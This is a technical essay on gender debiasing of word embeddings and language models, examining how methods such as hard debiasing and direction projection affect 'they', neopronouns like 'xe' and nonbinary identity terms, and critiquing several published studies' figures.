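One of the analogies generated after debiasing pairs "hers" with "theirs", as if "theirs" were the masculine counterpart. Before debiasing, the list paired "hers" with "yours". None of the ten crowdworkers judged the new pair appropriate, and none judged it biased. The step from "hers" to "theirs" runs in the masculine direction because "hers" is exempt from debiasing and keeps its feminine component, while "theirs" has none. This suggests that debiasing did not push "theirs" toward the masculine pole. When the exempt word is masculine, a neutral word takes the feminine place instead, as in the pairs "childhood"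 and "boyhood" or "politician" and "statesman".

Soft debiasing, a milder variant, relies less on the word lists. It applies one linear transformation to every word, including "he" and "they". The transformation is chosen to shrink the gender component of the words on the neutral list while changing the similarities between all words as little as possible. Soft debiasing was less effective than hard debiasing at removing stereotypes.

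### Adding "they" to the pairs

If the problem is that "they" is on no list, one remedy would be to list it with "he" and "she". Manzini, Lim and colleagues (2019) provide the mathematics for this in *Black is to Criminal as Caucasian is to Police*. They wanted to remove racial and religious stereotypes, which involve more than two groups, so they replaced word pairs with larger sets. Their method subtracts each set's average from its members, finds the main directions of what is left, and applies the same neutralise and equalise formulas.

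Manzini and colleagues tested it on word2vec vectors trained on about 56 million sentences by Reddit users from the United States. They measured the average cosine distance between words for groups and words that should be unrelated to them, where 1 means no association. Hard debiasing raised this distance from 0.892 to 0.925 for race and from 0.859 to 0.934 for religion. They say that gender is not binary either, but they took their gender vocabulary from earlier studies of masculine and feminine words and did not test a set such as {he, she, they}. The formulas still determine much of what would happen with such a set.

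If the method keeps a single direction, the last fraction in the equalise formula can only point one way or the other along it. That leaves two possible vectors for three pronouns, so two of the pronouns must become identical. If the other gendered pairs keep the direction close to the usual he–she line, "they" gets exactly the same vector as "he" or "she", whichever it was closer to on that line.

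In Responsibly's figures, the midpoint between "he" and "she" is 0.053, on the feminine side of zero. If adding "they" barely changed the direction, a "they" that started at exactly 0 would be slightly closer to "he" and would become "he". It would move all the way to the masculine pole only because someone had included it.

If the word list has few other pairs, the outcome could be the reverse. The largest difference within {he, she, they} may well be between "they" and the two gendered pronouns, and that difference is probably mostly plurality. A single direction would then capture it, and equalising would merge "he" with "she" and put "they" at the opposite end. Neutral words would keep their gender stereotypes but lose part of what marks them as singular or plural.

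Using two directions avoids the merger. The formula then places the three pronouns on a circle, where they stay distinct as long as they lie in different directions from its centre. With the vectors of the worked example, scaled to length 1, "they" would be 125 degrees from "he" and 134 from "she", while "he" and "she" would be 101 degrees apart. But every neutral word loses its components along both directions, so a noun such as "students" would again lose some of its plural meaning.

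The other sets would also need third members for the second direction to represent more than one pronoun. English has some candidates, such as "parent" beside "mother" and "father". But "parent" leaves gender unstated, so a direction fitted on such words would represent unstated gender rather than nonbinary gender. Manzini and colleagues also point out that with more than two groups, the ends of a direction no longer correspond to particular groups. A position on such a line could not mean "more nonbinary" in the way that a position on the he–she line means "more feminine".

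### What removing the direction leaves behind

Manzini and colleagues describe a finding by Gonen and Goldberg (2019) that words with similar gender biases still cluster together after the bias component is removed. "Nurse", for example, may be equally distant from "he" and "she" yet remain close to "receptionist", which originally had a similar gender bias. Manzini and colleagues repeated the procedure on their own embeddings and found that clusters remained there too. Removing more directions weakened the link between a word's original bias and its present neighbours.

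If "they" started out among masculine-leaning words, it would probably still be among them after hard debiasing. One could check whether debiasing had increased this lean by finding the nearest neighbours of "they" before and after, and comparing how many in each set originally leaned masculine or feminine.

In *What Does Debiasing Really Remove?*, Kresin, Dieffi and Caspi (2026) measured what was lost and what remained as they removed increasing numbers of components from GloVe, word2vec and FastText vectors. They fitted the components on pairs such as "he" and "she" and applied the projection without an equalise step. The first component accounted for about 48% of the variation, and the first five for nearly 80%. Removing only the first reduced direct bias, the average distance of neutral words from zero on the gender line, to almost nothing. Part of this reduction is guaranteed because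 direct bias measures position along nearly the same line that the projection removes.

Kresin and colleagues also measured bias with the word-embedding association test, which compares a word's average cosine with one set of words to its average cosine with another. This score did not drop comparably. It rose and fell as they removed further components, in a different pattern for each embedding. Meanwhile, the vectors moved further from their original positions and, on the whole, kept fewer of their original neighbours. Removing components beyond the first therefore erased more and more ordinary meaning but reduced direct bias little further.

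The association test would be more informative about "they" than the word's position on the he–she line. After a plain projection, the test could still detect a lean like the one toward "lady" in the worked example. After hard debiasing, a test that used only equalised pairs would give exactly zero for "they", whatever its neighbours were, so the test would have to use gendered words that the equalise step had not changed.

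### How far neutral words lean beforehand

The cosine between a word's vectors before and after neutralising is √(1 − a²), where a is the word's original position on the he–she line. Bolukbasi and colleagues found that 327 occupation words were on average 0.08 from zero. Neutralising barely moves a word at that distance, giving a cosine of 0.997. Even if "they" leaned as strongly as "he" does in Responsibly's figures, at 0.362, the cosine would be 0.93.

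This is good evidence that hard debiasing leaves most of the vector for "they" intact, though much of what remains reflects its plural use. The same formula applies to "xe" and "nonbinary" wherever the method neutralises them, but a rare word's vector may hold little usable information even before debiasing.

The direction of the lean matters as well as its size. Bailey, Williams and Cimpian (2022) tested whether words for people in general are closer to words for men than to words for women in *Based on billions of words on the internet, people = men*. They compared 30 words for people, such as "person", "someone" and "humanity", with 36 words for men and 38 for women, using FastText vectors trained on more than 630 billion words from 2.96 billion web pages.

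The average cosine was 0.16 with the words for men and 0.14 with the words for women. The effect size, d, was 0.465, which is conventionally medium. It measures the difference relative to how much the scores vary from word to word, not a distance on the he–she line. A preregistered replication with GloVe vectors gave a larger effect of 0.67. Bailey and colleagues also found the pattern in vectors trained on biomedical text.

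The effect was nearly as large, at 0.43, when Bailey and colleagues removed "he", "man" and related forms, together with their feminine counterparts. They removed these words because English speakers have long used "he" and "man" for people in general, which would bring those words closer to "person" for purely grammatical reasons. The words for men were also not significantly more frequent in the corpus than those for women.

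They then tested 538 personality traits and 252 verbs, and found that both were closer to the words for men than to the words for women (d = 0.286 for traits, 0.264 for verbs). The words for women were closer to traits stereotypical of women than to traits stereotypical of men, while the words for men were about equally close to both. This resembles Responsibly's table, where "men" began near zero and "women" did not. In both cases, the masculine word behaves more like the unmarked one.

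"They" contributed to this result. The article's *Supplementary online materials* list "they", "them" and "their" among the 30 words for people, and six raters gave each of the three an average of 8.83 out of 9 for how well it fits the concept. There is no separate gender score for any of the three. Bailey and colleagues repeated the analysis 30 times, leaving out one word each time, and found the masculine lean every time. So the result doesn't depend on "they", but "they" itself could lean less than the average, or not at all.

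The comparison is similar to measuring a word's position on the he–she line. For vectors of length 1, the average cosine with the words for men minus the average cosine with the words for women equals the word's position along the line joining the two groups' averages, multiplied by the distance between those averages. The mean difference in the main study was 0.017. If the averages were 0.25 apart, words for people would on average be about 0.07 toward the masculine side, a lean similar in size to an occupation word's. Bailey and colleagues did not measure "they" on this line or on the line between "he" and "she".

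If "they" shares the masculine lean, neutralising the word would only remove that lean, as in the worked example. These figures give no evidence that neutralising "they" makes it more masculine.

The findings do not extend to nonbinary identity terms. Bailey and colleagues say their method does not isolate nonbinary people, and suggest that the general concept of a person may marginalise nonbinary people even more than it does women.

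The web text behind these vectors mixes singular and plural "they". Schmitz (2023) separated them in *He, she, they, they*, a pilot study presented as conference slides. Schmitz took 1,000 sentences from a corpus of American English, with at least 30 examples each of "he", "she", singular "they" and plural "they", and checked by hand whether each "they" was singular or plural. Schmitz then gave each occurrence of a pronoun its own vector by averaging the vectors of the five words before it and the five after it.

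Schmitz then trained a simple model to predict these vectors from the words' spelling, and compared the pronouns on two measures. The first is the length of a pronoun's vector, which Schmitz interprets as how much else in the vocabulary the pronoun activates. Singular "they" fell between plural "they" on one side and "he" and "she" on the other. The second is how strongly the vector correlates with its 20 nearest neighbours. Singular "they" scored highest, which Schmitz suggests may be because it belongs to both the singular and the plural pronouns. A classifier that identified words by this second measure most often confused singular "they" with "anybody", "anyone" and plural "they".

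This is some evidence that singular "they" appears in different contexts from plural "they", although the sample is small. It does not show where singular "they" falls between "he" and "she", because Schmitz did not measure the he–she line. Vectors of the same length can point in any direction, so a middling length does not place a word in the middle of that line.

Schmitz's way of building vectors would also change what hard debiasing does to "they", because each occurrence would take its gender component from the words around it. Hard debiasing removes that component from neutral words, so only exempt neighbours would contribute. In Responsibly's run "sister" ends up at 0.380, so a "they" with "sister" as the only exempt word among its ten neighbours would be at 0.038 on the feminine side. The list would therefore affect "they" even though the pronoun's own entry in the embedding was at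 zero.

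## Neopronouns and identity terms in GloVe and BERT: the 2021 subspace test

If a direction fitted on "he" and "she" leaves out "xe", one could add "xe" to the word list and fit the direction again. Dev and colleagues tried this in 2021, as part of a study of how GloVe and BERT represent pronouns and identity terms. Both models are old, and newer ones handle pronouns better. The study is still useful because it reports enough figures to check its conclusions, and those figures don't support its conclusion about the extended direction.

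### What the models had to learn from

Dev and colleagues counted pronouns in a March 2021 copy of English Wikipedia, which contains about 4.5 billion words. "He" appears over 15 million times, "they" 4.9 million and "she" 4.8 million. "Ze" appears 7,400 times, "xe" 4,500 and "ey" 2,900, so "he" is more than 3,000 times as common as "xe".

Even these small numbers are too high, because most of the matches are not pronouns. "Xe" is usually the name of an organisation, and "ze" is usually a Polish word. In the example sentences, "ey" is a Faroese diphthong, "em" comes from "em dash", "xem" appears in a line of Vietnamese, and "zir" is part of a place name from the First World War.

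In a word embedding trained on this text, the vector for "xe" therefore mostly represents an organisation. This is worse than the vector for "they" mostly representing the plural, because plural "they" is still a pronoun and often refers to people. The Non-Binary Wiki, a separate site, contains real uses of neopronouns, but Dev and colleagues found mostly short biographies there, with little variety in their sentences.

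### Some rare words have sensible neighbours

Dev and colleagues trained GloVe on Wikipedia, using 50 numbers to represent each word. The table combines several of their results. The frequencies come from a broader sample of English, and the third column gives each word's average cosine similarity to a list of occupation words.

| Word | Uses per million words | Average cosine with occupations | Two nearest neighbours |
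|---|---|---|---|
| he | 4,900 | 0.51 | his, man |
| they | 3,160 | 0.40 | their, them |
| she | 1,820 | 0.50 | her, woman |
| transgender | 8.1 | 0.26 | lesbian, lgbt |
| queer | 5.7 | 0.18 | lesbian, lgbtq |
| ze | 1.2 | 0.12 | ya, gan |
| xe | 0.5 | −0.05 | xa, gtx |
| nonbinary | 0.2 | 0.01 | genderqueer, transsexual |
| genderqueer | 0.1 | 0.05 | pansexual, nonbinary |

"Nonbinary" is not particularly close to any occupation. Its cosine with "doctor" is 0.04, compared with 0.81 for "man" and 0.79 for "woman". Dev and colleagues conclude that occupational stereotypes, the main subject of research on gender bias, are not the main problem for nonbinary people. That seems right, but a cosine near zero does not make "nonbinary" a neutral word for a person, because a neutral word should be fairly close to occupations in general, as "they" is.

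The third column also roughly follows word frequency. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2020) point out in *Double-Hard Debias* that common and rare words tend to occupy different regions of a word embedding regardless of meaning. "Doctor" is more common than "nonbinary", so some of the distance between them may have nothing to do with gender.

Rarity alone does not turn a vector into noise. "Nonbinary" is even rarer than "xe", yet seven of its ten nearest neighbours are words about gender or sexuality, as are eight of the ten for "genderqueer". None of the five listed neighbours of "xe" is a pronoun or a word for a person. A likelier reason for the difference is that "nonbinary" on Wikipedia nearly always concerns gender, while "xe" hardly ever does. The vector for "nonbinary" is still rough, since its ten neighbours also include "chorti" and "hitchhikers".

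Judging by its neighbours, "xe" looks like noise in this embedding, though Dev and colleagues did not test whether its position changes between training runs. The vectors for the identity terms do carry meaning, and removing the he–she direction would probably leave most of it in place, because what "nonbinary" shares with "genderqueer" has little to do with the difference between "he" and "she". But that shared meaning may be mainly the topic of gender identity rather than a gender, since "cisgender" is also among the neighbours of "nonbinary".

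The identity terms also carry negative associations. Dev and colleagues used the word-embedding association test to compare masculine and feminine words with nonbinary ones, measuring how close each group is to pleasant words such as "joy" and unpleasant ones such as "agony". The score was 0.916, where 0 means no difference. It was only 0.2 with the pronouns alone and 0.718 with the other words alone. When they compared single words with a list of adjectives, "good" was among the closest to "man" and "woman", "dishonest" to "transman", and "unkind" to "transwoman".

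Frequency might also contribute to these scores, but if it were the main cause, the pronouns should not have the lowest score, because the pronoun sets differ enormously in frequency. The pattern makes more sense if "xe" has too little meaning to be pleasant or unpleasant, while "genderqueer" reflects the tone of the text around it. Removing the he–she direction is not designed to correct that, so an embedding could pass every test of bias between men and women and still place words for nonbinary people among insults.

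### One direction for all the pronouns

For the subspace test, Dev and colleagues used three sets of words. The binary set has twelve, including "he", "she", "girl" and "male". The nonbinary set has "they", "them" and ten neopronoun forms, such as "xe", "zir" and "ey". The combined set has all 24. No set includes "nonbinary" or any other nonbinary identity term, so the test covers nonbinary gender only through pronouns.

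They ran principal component analysis on each set and compared the resulting directions by cosine distance (1 minus the cosine). They reasoned that if the combined set captured gender in general, its direction should be close to those from both smaller sets. The combined direction was 1.48 from the binary direction and 1.93 from the nonbinary one. They concluded that a direction fitted on all the words aligns more with binary gender, and so would not work well for nonbinary genders. They added that, because the neopronouns had such poor vectors, the combined direction probably reflects word frequency rather than gender.

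The problem with this comparison is that a principal component is a line that doesn't point either way. Software has to report it as an arrow, but the opposite arrow would be equally correct. In *Resolving the Sign Ambiguity in the Singular Value Decomposition*, Bro, Acar and Kolda (2007) explain that the choice results from how the software keeps its calculations stable and has no meaning in the data. They show two standard functions in MATLAB, a program for numerical computing, returning opposite arrows for the same small table of numbers. In a face-recognition example, a component that looks like a face on one run appears as its photographic negative on another.

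Cosine distance depends on which way the arrows point. It runs from 0 for identical arrows, through 1 for arrows at right angles, to 2 for opposite ones. To compare two lines, one should ignore the sign of the cosine:

| Directions compared | Published distance | Cosine | Distance with one arrow reversed | Angle between the lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary and combined | 1.48 | −0.48 | 0.52 | 61° |
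| Nonbinary and combined | 1.93 | −0.93 | 0.07 | 22° |

The combined direction is therefore almost the same line as the nonbinary one, and much further from the binary one. This reverses the ranking that Dev and colleagues give. The result comes from arithmetic on their two published figures, and it assumes that each figure compares one component with another, as a single cosine implies. Both published distances are also above 1, which is odd because, if the signs of the cosines were meaningful, the combined direction would point away from both of the sets used to compute it.

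The corrected ranking does not show that the combined direction represents nonbinary gender. An invented example shows why. Each word has two numbers, the first for frequency and the second for gender: he = (3, 1), she = (3, −1), they = (3, 0) and xe = (−3, 0). "He" and "she" differ only in gender, so the binary pair gives a gender direction. The nonbinary direction is frequency, the only difference between "they" and "xe". Frequency also varies most across all four words, because "xe" is so far from the rest. The combined and nonbinary directions therefore lie on the same line, and their cosine distance is 0 or 2, depending on whether they point the same way or opposite ways.

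Removing that line would not change the distance between "he" and "she", but it would give "they" and "xe" the same vector. Adding neopronouns to make the method more inclusive would thus preserve the he–she difference and remove the difference between common and rare words.

The real sets resemble this example. The nonbinary set has two very common words and ten rare ones, and the combined set adds twelve words that are mostly far more common than the neopronouns. The largest variation in both sets is therefore most likely between common and rare words. Dev and colleagues' remark about frequency fits the corrected ranking better than their own. Their practical conclusion that the combined direction would serve nonbinary people badly still holds, but for a different reason, which is that the direction probably has little to do with anyone's gender.

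With a cosine of 0.48, removing the combined direction would eliminate only about 23% of the squared length of a vector along the binary line. The binary line itself may not be purely about gender, because Dev and colleagues list their words individually and do not mention centring them in pairs, a step in hard debiasing. Without that step, the largest difference among the twelve words might partly reflect the difference between pronouns such as "his" and nouns such as "girl".

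One could test the frequency explanation by replacing the ten neopronouns with ten equally rare words unrelated to gender, such as obscure place names. If the combined direction barely changed, the neopronouns' effect on it would be due mostly to their rarity.

### Frequency in the he–she direction itself

Word frequency often dominates word embeddings. Mu and Viswanath (2017), in *All-but-the-Top*, found that a word's position on the first two principal components of an embedding's whole vocabulary largely reflects how common the word is. *Semantic burstiness across principal directions of textual variation* (2026) describes the same pattern, in which the main direction separates words such as "the" and "of" from rarer words with more specific meanings unless one first removes the most frequent words.

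Word frequency can also affect a direction fitted only on masculine and feminine words, because masculine and feminine words are not equally common. Valentini, Fernandez Slezak and colleagues (2023), in *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics*, counted 11.8 million uses of "he" and 3.5 million of "she" in their processed copy of Wikipedia. They measured how much closer each word was to eight feminine words than to eight masculine ones. In a ready-made GloVe embedding, the 3,000 or so most frequent words leaned masculine and the less frequent ones leaned feminine. In word2vec, the hundred most frequent words leaned clearly masculine.

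Valentini and colleagues shuffled all the words of Wikipedia at random, five times, and trained new embeddings on the shuffled text to rule out the possibility that common words really appear in more masculine contexts. Shuffling keeps each word's frequency but removes any connection between a word and its neighbours. Frequent words still leaned strongly masculine in both kinds of embedding, and rare words still leaned feminine in GloVe. A measure based directly on how often words occur together did not depend on frequency in this way, although it leaned slightly masculine throughout.

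"They" is one of the most common words in English, so it could lean masculine for that reason alone. "Xe" and "nonbinary" could lean feminine in GloVe merely because they are rare. Valentini and colleagues report averages over many words and do not give figures for these three. If the lean exists, removing the he–she direction removes it. "Nonbinary" would then move away from the feminine pole, as other rare words would, without any change in the information about nonbinary people in the embedding.

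The effect may also explain part of the masculine lean that Bailey and colleagues found in words for people. However, Valentini and colleagues suspect that the effect is caused by a difference in frequency between masculine and feminine words, and the masculine and feminine words that Bailey and colleagues used did not differ significantly in frequency.

Wang and colleagues showed that word frequency alters the gender direction. They trained GloVe on a large collection of English text, then duplicated the sentences containing "boy" and trained it again. The length of the difference vector between "boy" and "girl" changed by 5.8%, compared with 1.8% for "man" and "woman". Its angle to the other gender difference vectors also changed. The duplicated sentences added no new contexts for "boy", so the change came from the word's frequency.

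Their remedy, Double-Hard Debias, removes a frequency component before applying hard debiasing. It first subtracts the average vector from every word and finds the main directions of the embedding. It then tries removing each direction separately. After each removal, it applies hard debiasing and runs a program that sorts the most masculine-leaning and most feminine-leaning words into two groups. The better the groups match the words' original leanings, the more bias remains, so the procedure keeps the removal that gives the worst match.

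This worked better than hard debiasing alone. With 500 words of each kind, the grouping matched the original leanings for 100% of words in the untreated GloVe vectors, 62.1% after hard debiasing and 55.5% after Double-Hard Debias. Chance is 50%. Wang and colleagues also tested a program that decides which person a pronoun refers to. On one type of sentence, it scored 29.0 points higher when the pronoun matched the gender stereotype of the person's job than when it did not. Hard debiasing reduced the gap to 19.7 points, and Double-Hard Debias reduced it to 7.7. Performance on word analogies barely changed.

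It is less certain that the removed component encodes word frequency. The procedure selects a direction by how much removing it helps debiasing, without checking whether the direction correlates with frequency. In GloVe it selected the second component, which fits the findings of Mu and Viswanath, but in word2vec it selected the eighth.

If the component tracks frequency, the extra step should affect unlisted words more than hard debiasing does, since "they" and "xe" are near opposite extremes of frequency. This may help identity terms that already have some meaning, such as "nonbinary". When Mu and Viswanath removed the average vector and the top two components from GloVe, the correlation between its similarities and human judgements on a rare-word test rose from 0.464 to 0.520. "Xe" would gain little, because the training text hardly contained it and adjusting the vectors can't make up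 for that.

### BERT on "they" and "xe"

Because BERT's vectors depend on context, it could in principle separate the pronoun "xe" from the organisation. Dev and colleagues tested it on pairs of sentences about a person with one of 919 names not strongly associated with men or women. The first sentence included a pronoun, as in someone going to the hospital for "their" appointment, and the second had a blank referring to the same person. BERT's top prediction for the blank was "he" after "his" in 86.1% of cases, "she" after "her" in 78.5%, and "they" after "their" in 52.1%. Its top prediction was never "xe" after "xir" or "ze" after "zir".

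The 52.1% result for "they" is probably too low. In seven of the 20 sentence patterns in the appendix, a singular verb follows the blank, as in "was feeling sick" or "eats lunch quickly". "They" is ungrammatical there, so BERT may give it a low probability for that reason alone. If BERT scored zero for "they" on those seven and all patterns counted equally, its score on the other 13 would be about 80%, similar to the result for "she". The real figure could be anywhere between 52.1% and 80%.

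The zeros for "xe" and "ze" occur because BERT fills a blank with an entry from its fixed vocabulary, which contains neither word. BERT therefore could not use these pronouns, which is a failure for people who go by them. But the zeros are little evidence of whether BERT's internal vectors distinguish "xe" from "he" in a sentence that already contains "xe".

Another test by Dev and colleagues bears on whether "they" behaves like a weaker version of "he". BERT filled in the missing pronoun in sentences that name someone's occupation. The average probability of "he" was 0.58 for stereotypically male occupations and 0.18 for stereotypically female ones, while "she" rose from 0.16 to 0.42. The probability of "they" hardly changed, at 0.13 and 0.11, so it did not follow either gendered pronoun. If "they" began to rise and fall with "he" after an edit, that would be evidence that the edit had pushed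 "they" toward "he".

Dev and colleagues also trained BERT to classify a hidden pronoun as singular or plural from the surrounding text. It correctly classified 83.3% of new plural sentences after training on "he" and plural "they", but 67.7% after training on singular and plural "they". The researchers interpreted this as evidence that BERT separates singular "they" from the plural less well than it does "he".

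Verb endings distinguish "he" from plural "they" but not singular "they" from plural "they", which could explain much of the gap. Every test sentence was also plural, so a classifier that always answered "plural" would have scored 100%. The two scores may differ only because one classifier had a stronger bias toward answering "plural".

Another problem is that the examples of singular "they" came from the Non-Binary Wiki, while those of "he" and plural "they" came from Wikipedia. A classifier could tell singular "they" from the plural by recognising the style of a short biography, without learning anything about the pronoun. This should have made the task easier, so it does not explain the lower score, but it weakens any claim that BERT had learned the distinction. It also weakens a more favourable observation in the appendix, that BERT's vectors for a hidden "he", "she" or singular "they"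 are similarly separable from those for plural "they". A convincing test would take both kinds of "they" from the same source and hide the names and topics that could distinguish them.

### Pronouns in pieces

BERT's missing "xe" is part of a wider problem with how language models split text into tokens, which are whole words if the words are common and fragments if they are rare. Byte-pair encoding, the method many current models use, starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of neighbouring pieces until the vocabulary reaches a set size. "Xem" occurs too rarely to become a single token, unlike "him".

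Ovalle, Mehrabi and colleagues found in *Tokenization Matters* (2023) that a typical tokeniser of this kind keeps "xe" whole but splits "xem" into "x" and "em", and "xir" into "x" and "ir". It averages 1.20 tokens per form of "he" and "she", and 1.87 per neopronoun form. A model using it therefore has no single input vector for "xem". A projection applied to the input vectors acts on "x" and "em" separately, and the vector for "em" is the same as in any other word that contains that token.

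Models also tend to make grammatical errors with the split forms. Ovalle and colleagues gave models from the Pythia family a person's pronouns, then tested whether they chose the right one for a later sentence. The smallest model was right 96.8% of the time for "he", 71.6% for "she" and 0.7% for "xe". It chose a version with a word such as "the" or "those" before the pronoun in 85% of the sentences with "xe", compared with 24% for "he", so it apparently treated "xe" as some kind of noun.

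To repair this, Ovalle and colleagues gave each form of "xe" its own token with a random starting vector. They then trained the model further on Wikipedia biographies with some of the gendered pronouns replaced by forms of "xe". With 10% replaced, accuracy on "xe" reached 14.5% with the original tokens and 37.8% with the new ones. It reached 53.6% when they trained only the token vectors. The best result was 58.4%, with half of the pronouns replaced.

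The result with the unchanged layers is the most informative about representation. Those layers had rarely processed "xe" as a pronoun, yet they used it correctly more than half the time once it had a suitable input vector. So what the model had learned about pronouns was not tied to "he" and "she". This suggests that the noise associated with "xe" comes from scarce data and split tokens rather than from the word itself.

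Ovalle and colleagues did not measure where the new vectors fell along the he–she direction. Their position could depend on which pronouns were replaced. Most Wikipedia biographies are about men, so "xe" may have been trained mainly on masculine contexts. If so, removing the he–she direction would also remove the resulting masculine lean from its vector, and the accuracy of "xe" afterwards would show whether the model relied on that lean.

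Later models have larger vocabularies. *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) compared ten tokenisers released between 2018 and 2024, with vocabularies of 32,000 to 200,000 tokens. A larger vocabulary generally means fewer split words, but whether a word stays whole still depends on its frequency, so "xem" may still be split.

A bigger change is that newer models can copy a neopronoun from the text they are given. *GRUFF* (Mewes, Lauscher and Gautam, 2026) tested seven models on German, where the neopronouns "xier" and "en" can go with gender-neutral nouns. Without an example in the text, the models almost never preferred a neopronoun, even after a gender-neutral noun, but they could reproduce one that an earlier sentence had used. A neopronoun's fixed input vector may therefore matter less in these models than what they compute from context.

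*Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)* (2025) reports that when newer models get a neopronoun wrong, most tend to replace it with "he" or "she" rather than "they". "Xe" and "ze" tend to become "she", while "ae", "co" and "thon" often become "he". These substitutions occur without anyone removing a gender direction, so if a model writes "she" for "xe" after an edit, that alone doesn't show that the edit pushed it toward "she".

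## What a model answers once the gender signal is gone: ambiguous images and missing pronouns

After an edit removes gender from a model, the model still has to choose a word. It may write "they", default to "he", or write something that isn't a pronoun. To know what the edit did, we have to compare that choice with what the unedited model would have written, and unedited models often already prefer the masculine.

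*Adapting Psycholinguistic Research for LLMs* (2025) found that models assign a higher probability to "he" than to "they" after a gender-neutral singular noun in English. The earlier language model in *Analysing Neural Language Models* (2019) defaulted to "he" and predicted "she" only when the sentence gave enough evidence of a woman. "He" was nearly four times as common as "she" in its training text, but frequency alone may not explain such defaults, because the same model's default for grammatical number was the rarer form.

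The default also depends on the prompt. According to *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task* (2025), models shift toward "they" and away from "he" when a prompt contains instructions and mentions gender. Comparing a model before and after an edit therefore requires identical prompts.

### Ambiguous images and two permitted answers

Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, studied four models that give text answers to questions about images. They used an image generator to make 60 pictures of faceless or obscured people for each of 15 occupations. A human annotator discarded any picture with visible signs of gender.

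When asked to describe what the person was doing, the two Qwen models and InternVL used neutral wording such as "the person" in essentially every case. LLaVA sometimes added a gender, usually male, as it did for 80% of delivery drivers. The researchers then asked for a one-word answer to "If you had to guess, is this person male or female?" The table gives the percentage of "male" answers for seven of the occupations.

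| Occupation | Women in the US workforce | Qwen2-VL | Qwen2.5-VL | LLaVA | InternVL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefighter | 5% | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Pilot | 7% | 63 | 58 | 88 | 88 |
| Florist | 66% | 85 | 83 | 88 | 82 |
| Nurse | 87% | 33 | 35 | 58 | 47 |
| Hairdresser | 92% | 88 | 88 | 97 | 92 |
| Preschool teacher | 97% | 40 | 47 | 73 | 53 |
| Makeup artist | 98% | 12 | 20 | 40 | 12 |

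The "male" default is strong but not universal, since all four models usually answered "female" for makeup artists. Neither answer is correct for any of these pictures, so a change in the percentages reflects a change in the model's guesses, not its accuracy.

Marin-Llobet and colleagues devised a measure of how close a model's internal representation of a picture is to gendered words before the model answers. A vision-language model divides a picture into patches and gives each patch a vector, which passes through the same layers as the vectors for text. The researchers convert a patch's vector at a given layer into the space of word vectors and find its 20 nearest neighbours in a list of 21 feminine and 21 masculine words. The patch's score is the average over those neighbours, with each feminine word counted as +1 and each masculine word as −1. The picture's score is the average over the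 5% of patches with the strongest scores in either direction.

The measure responds to gender. It stayed near zero for pictures without people, and randomly reassigning the words to the two genders removed 98% of the signal. But the list contains no neutral words, so all 20 neighbours must be gendered. A score of zero means an even mix of masculine and feminine neighbours, and can't show whether a patch is close to "person" or "they".

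For florists, hairdressers and preschool teachers, the scores leaned feminine in the middle layers and then dropped sharply near the output. For firefighters and construction workers, the masculine lean lasted to the end. A version of Qwen2-VL without instruction training showed a milder drop, so instruction training seems to have strengthened the pattern rather than created it.

### Taking the gender direction out of the picture

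Marin-Llobet and colleagues tested whether Qwen2-VL uses the feminine association when it answers, which these scores alone do not show. They used the direction between the average vectors of masculine and feminine words, and projected it out of every image patch at layer 16, where the feminine scores peaked. They left the text vectors and all other layers alone, then reran the forced choice on 20 pictures for each of seven occupations.

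"Female" answers fell from 65% to 30% for nurses, from 60% to 40% for preschool teachers, from 50% to 40% for librarians and from 45% to 30% for pilots. Firefighters stayed at 0%. Each occupation had 20 pictures, so the count fell from 13 to 6 for nurses and by only two pictures for librarians. Across the four occupations that changed, "female" answers fell from 44 out of 80 to 28.

The scores for the female-leaning occupations fell too, by roughly 60% to 90%. This drop is weaker evidence than the answers, because the score relies on the same kinds of words as the deleted direction.

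The edited model was not simply guessing at random, or it would have labeled about half of the firefighters "female".

The researchers also tried the reverse, adding the difference between the average patch vectors of visibly female and visibly male people to 30 pictures from each of three occupations that the models usually labelled male. Large enough additions in the middle layers raised the share of "female" answers in Qwen2-VL from about 22% to 100%. In LLaVA, the share reached about 97% before larger additions degraded the text. Adding a random vector of the same length changed the share by only a few points.

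Marin-Llobet and colleagues conclude that the random vector rules out damage as the explanation for the projection's effect, but it does so only for the addition. They report no matching control for the projection. Projecting out a random direction would be a weak control, since it would barely change the vectors. A better control would project out a direction that carries about as much of the patch vectors as the gender direction does, such as the difference between words for indoor and outdoor places. If nurses also became "male" after that projection, losing almost any visual information would be enough to make the model default to "male".

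The replacement value could matter too, as in the worked example, and using the average instead of zero would test this.

The wording of the question, which names "male" first, may also influence the answer. *GKnow* reports an order effect in Olmo-7B, an unedited text model. When a prompt about the gender of doctors offered "men or women", the words "male" and "men" had a combined probability of 33.7%, against 19.5% for "female" and "women". With "women or men", the figures were 22.7% and 25.2%, and the most probable single word changed from "male" to "women". This is one prompt in a different model, but a model with less visual evidence might rely more on the order of the options. Asking the question in both orders would show whether Qwen2-VL does.

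I think the answers shifted toward the masculine default because the projection removed evidence for "female" that the model was using. The experiment doesn't test "they", because the question offered no neutral answer. When asked an open question, the same model described nearly every person neutrally. Repeating the projection with that question would show whether the model still writes "the person" or switches to "the man", which is much more relevant to "they".

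### The same slide in translation

*From Gender Priors to Contextual Disambiguation in MT* (Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar shift in a better-controlled translation experiment. The experiment used English sentences in which "he" or "she" reveals the gender of someone such as a cook or a housekeeper. Italian, French and Spanish usually mark that gender on the article, so the translation shows whether the model used the pronoun.

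They ranked attention heads, the components that carry information from one word's position to another's, by how much weight each put on the English pronoun while the model was writing the translated occupation. They then set the outputs of the 4 to 17 highest-ranked heads, less than 3% of the total, to zero. Among sentences the models had handled correctly, 19% to 79% of the feminine articles flipped to masculine, depending on the model and language, while only 0.6% to 9.5% of the masculine ones flipped to feminine. Zeroing up to 20 random heads left the probabilities largely unchanged.

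Unlike the faceless pictures, these sentences state the person's gender, so the flips are errors. They are hard to explain as general damage, because the models still wrote masculine articles for "he". The comparison with randomly chosen heads doesn't fully rule out general damage, though, since most of those heads may contribute little to any particular sentence. Manna and colleagues also caution that masculine information may travel through other components, in which case the asymmetry would partly reflect which heads they zeroed.

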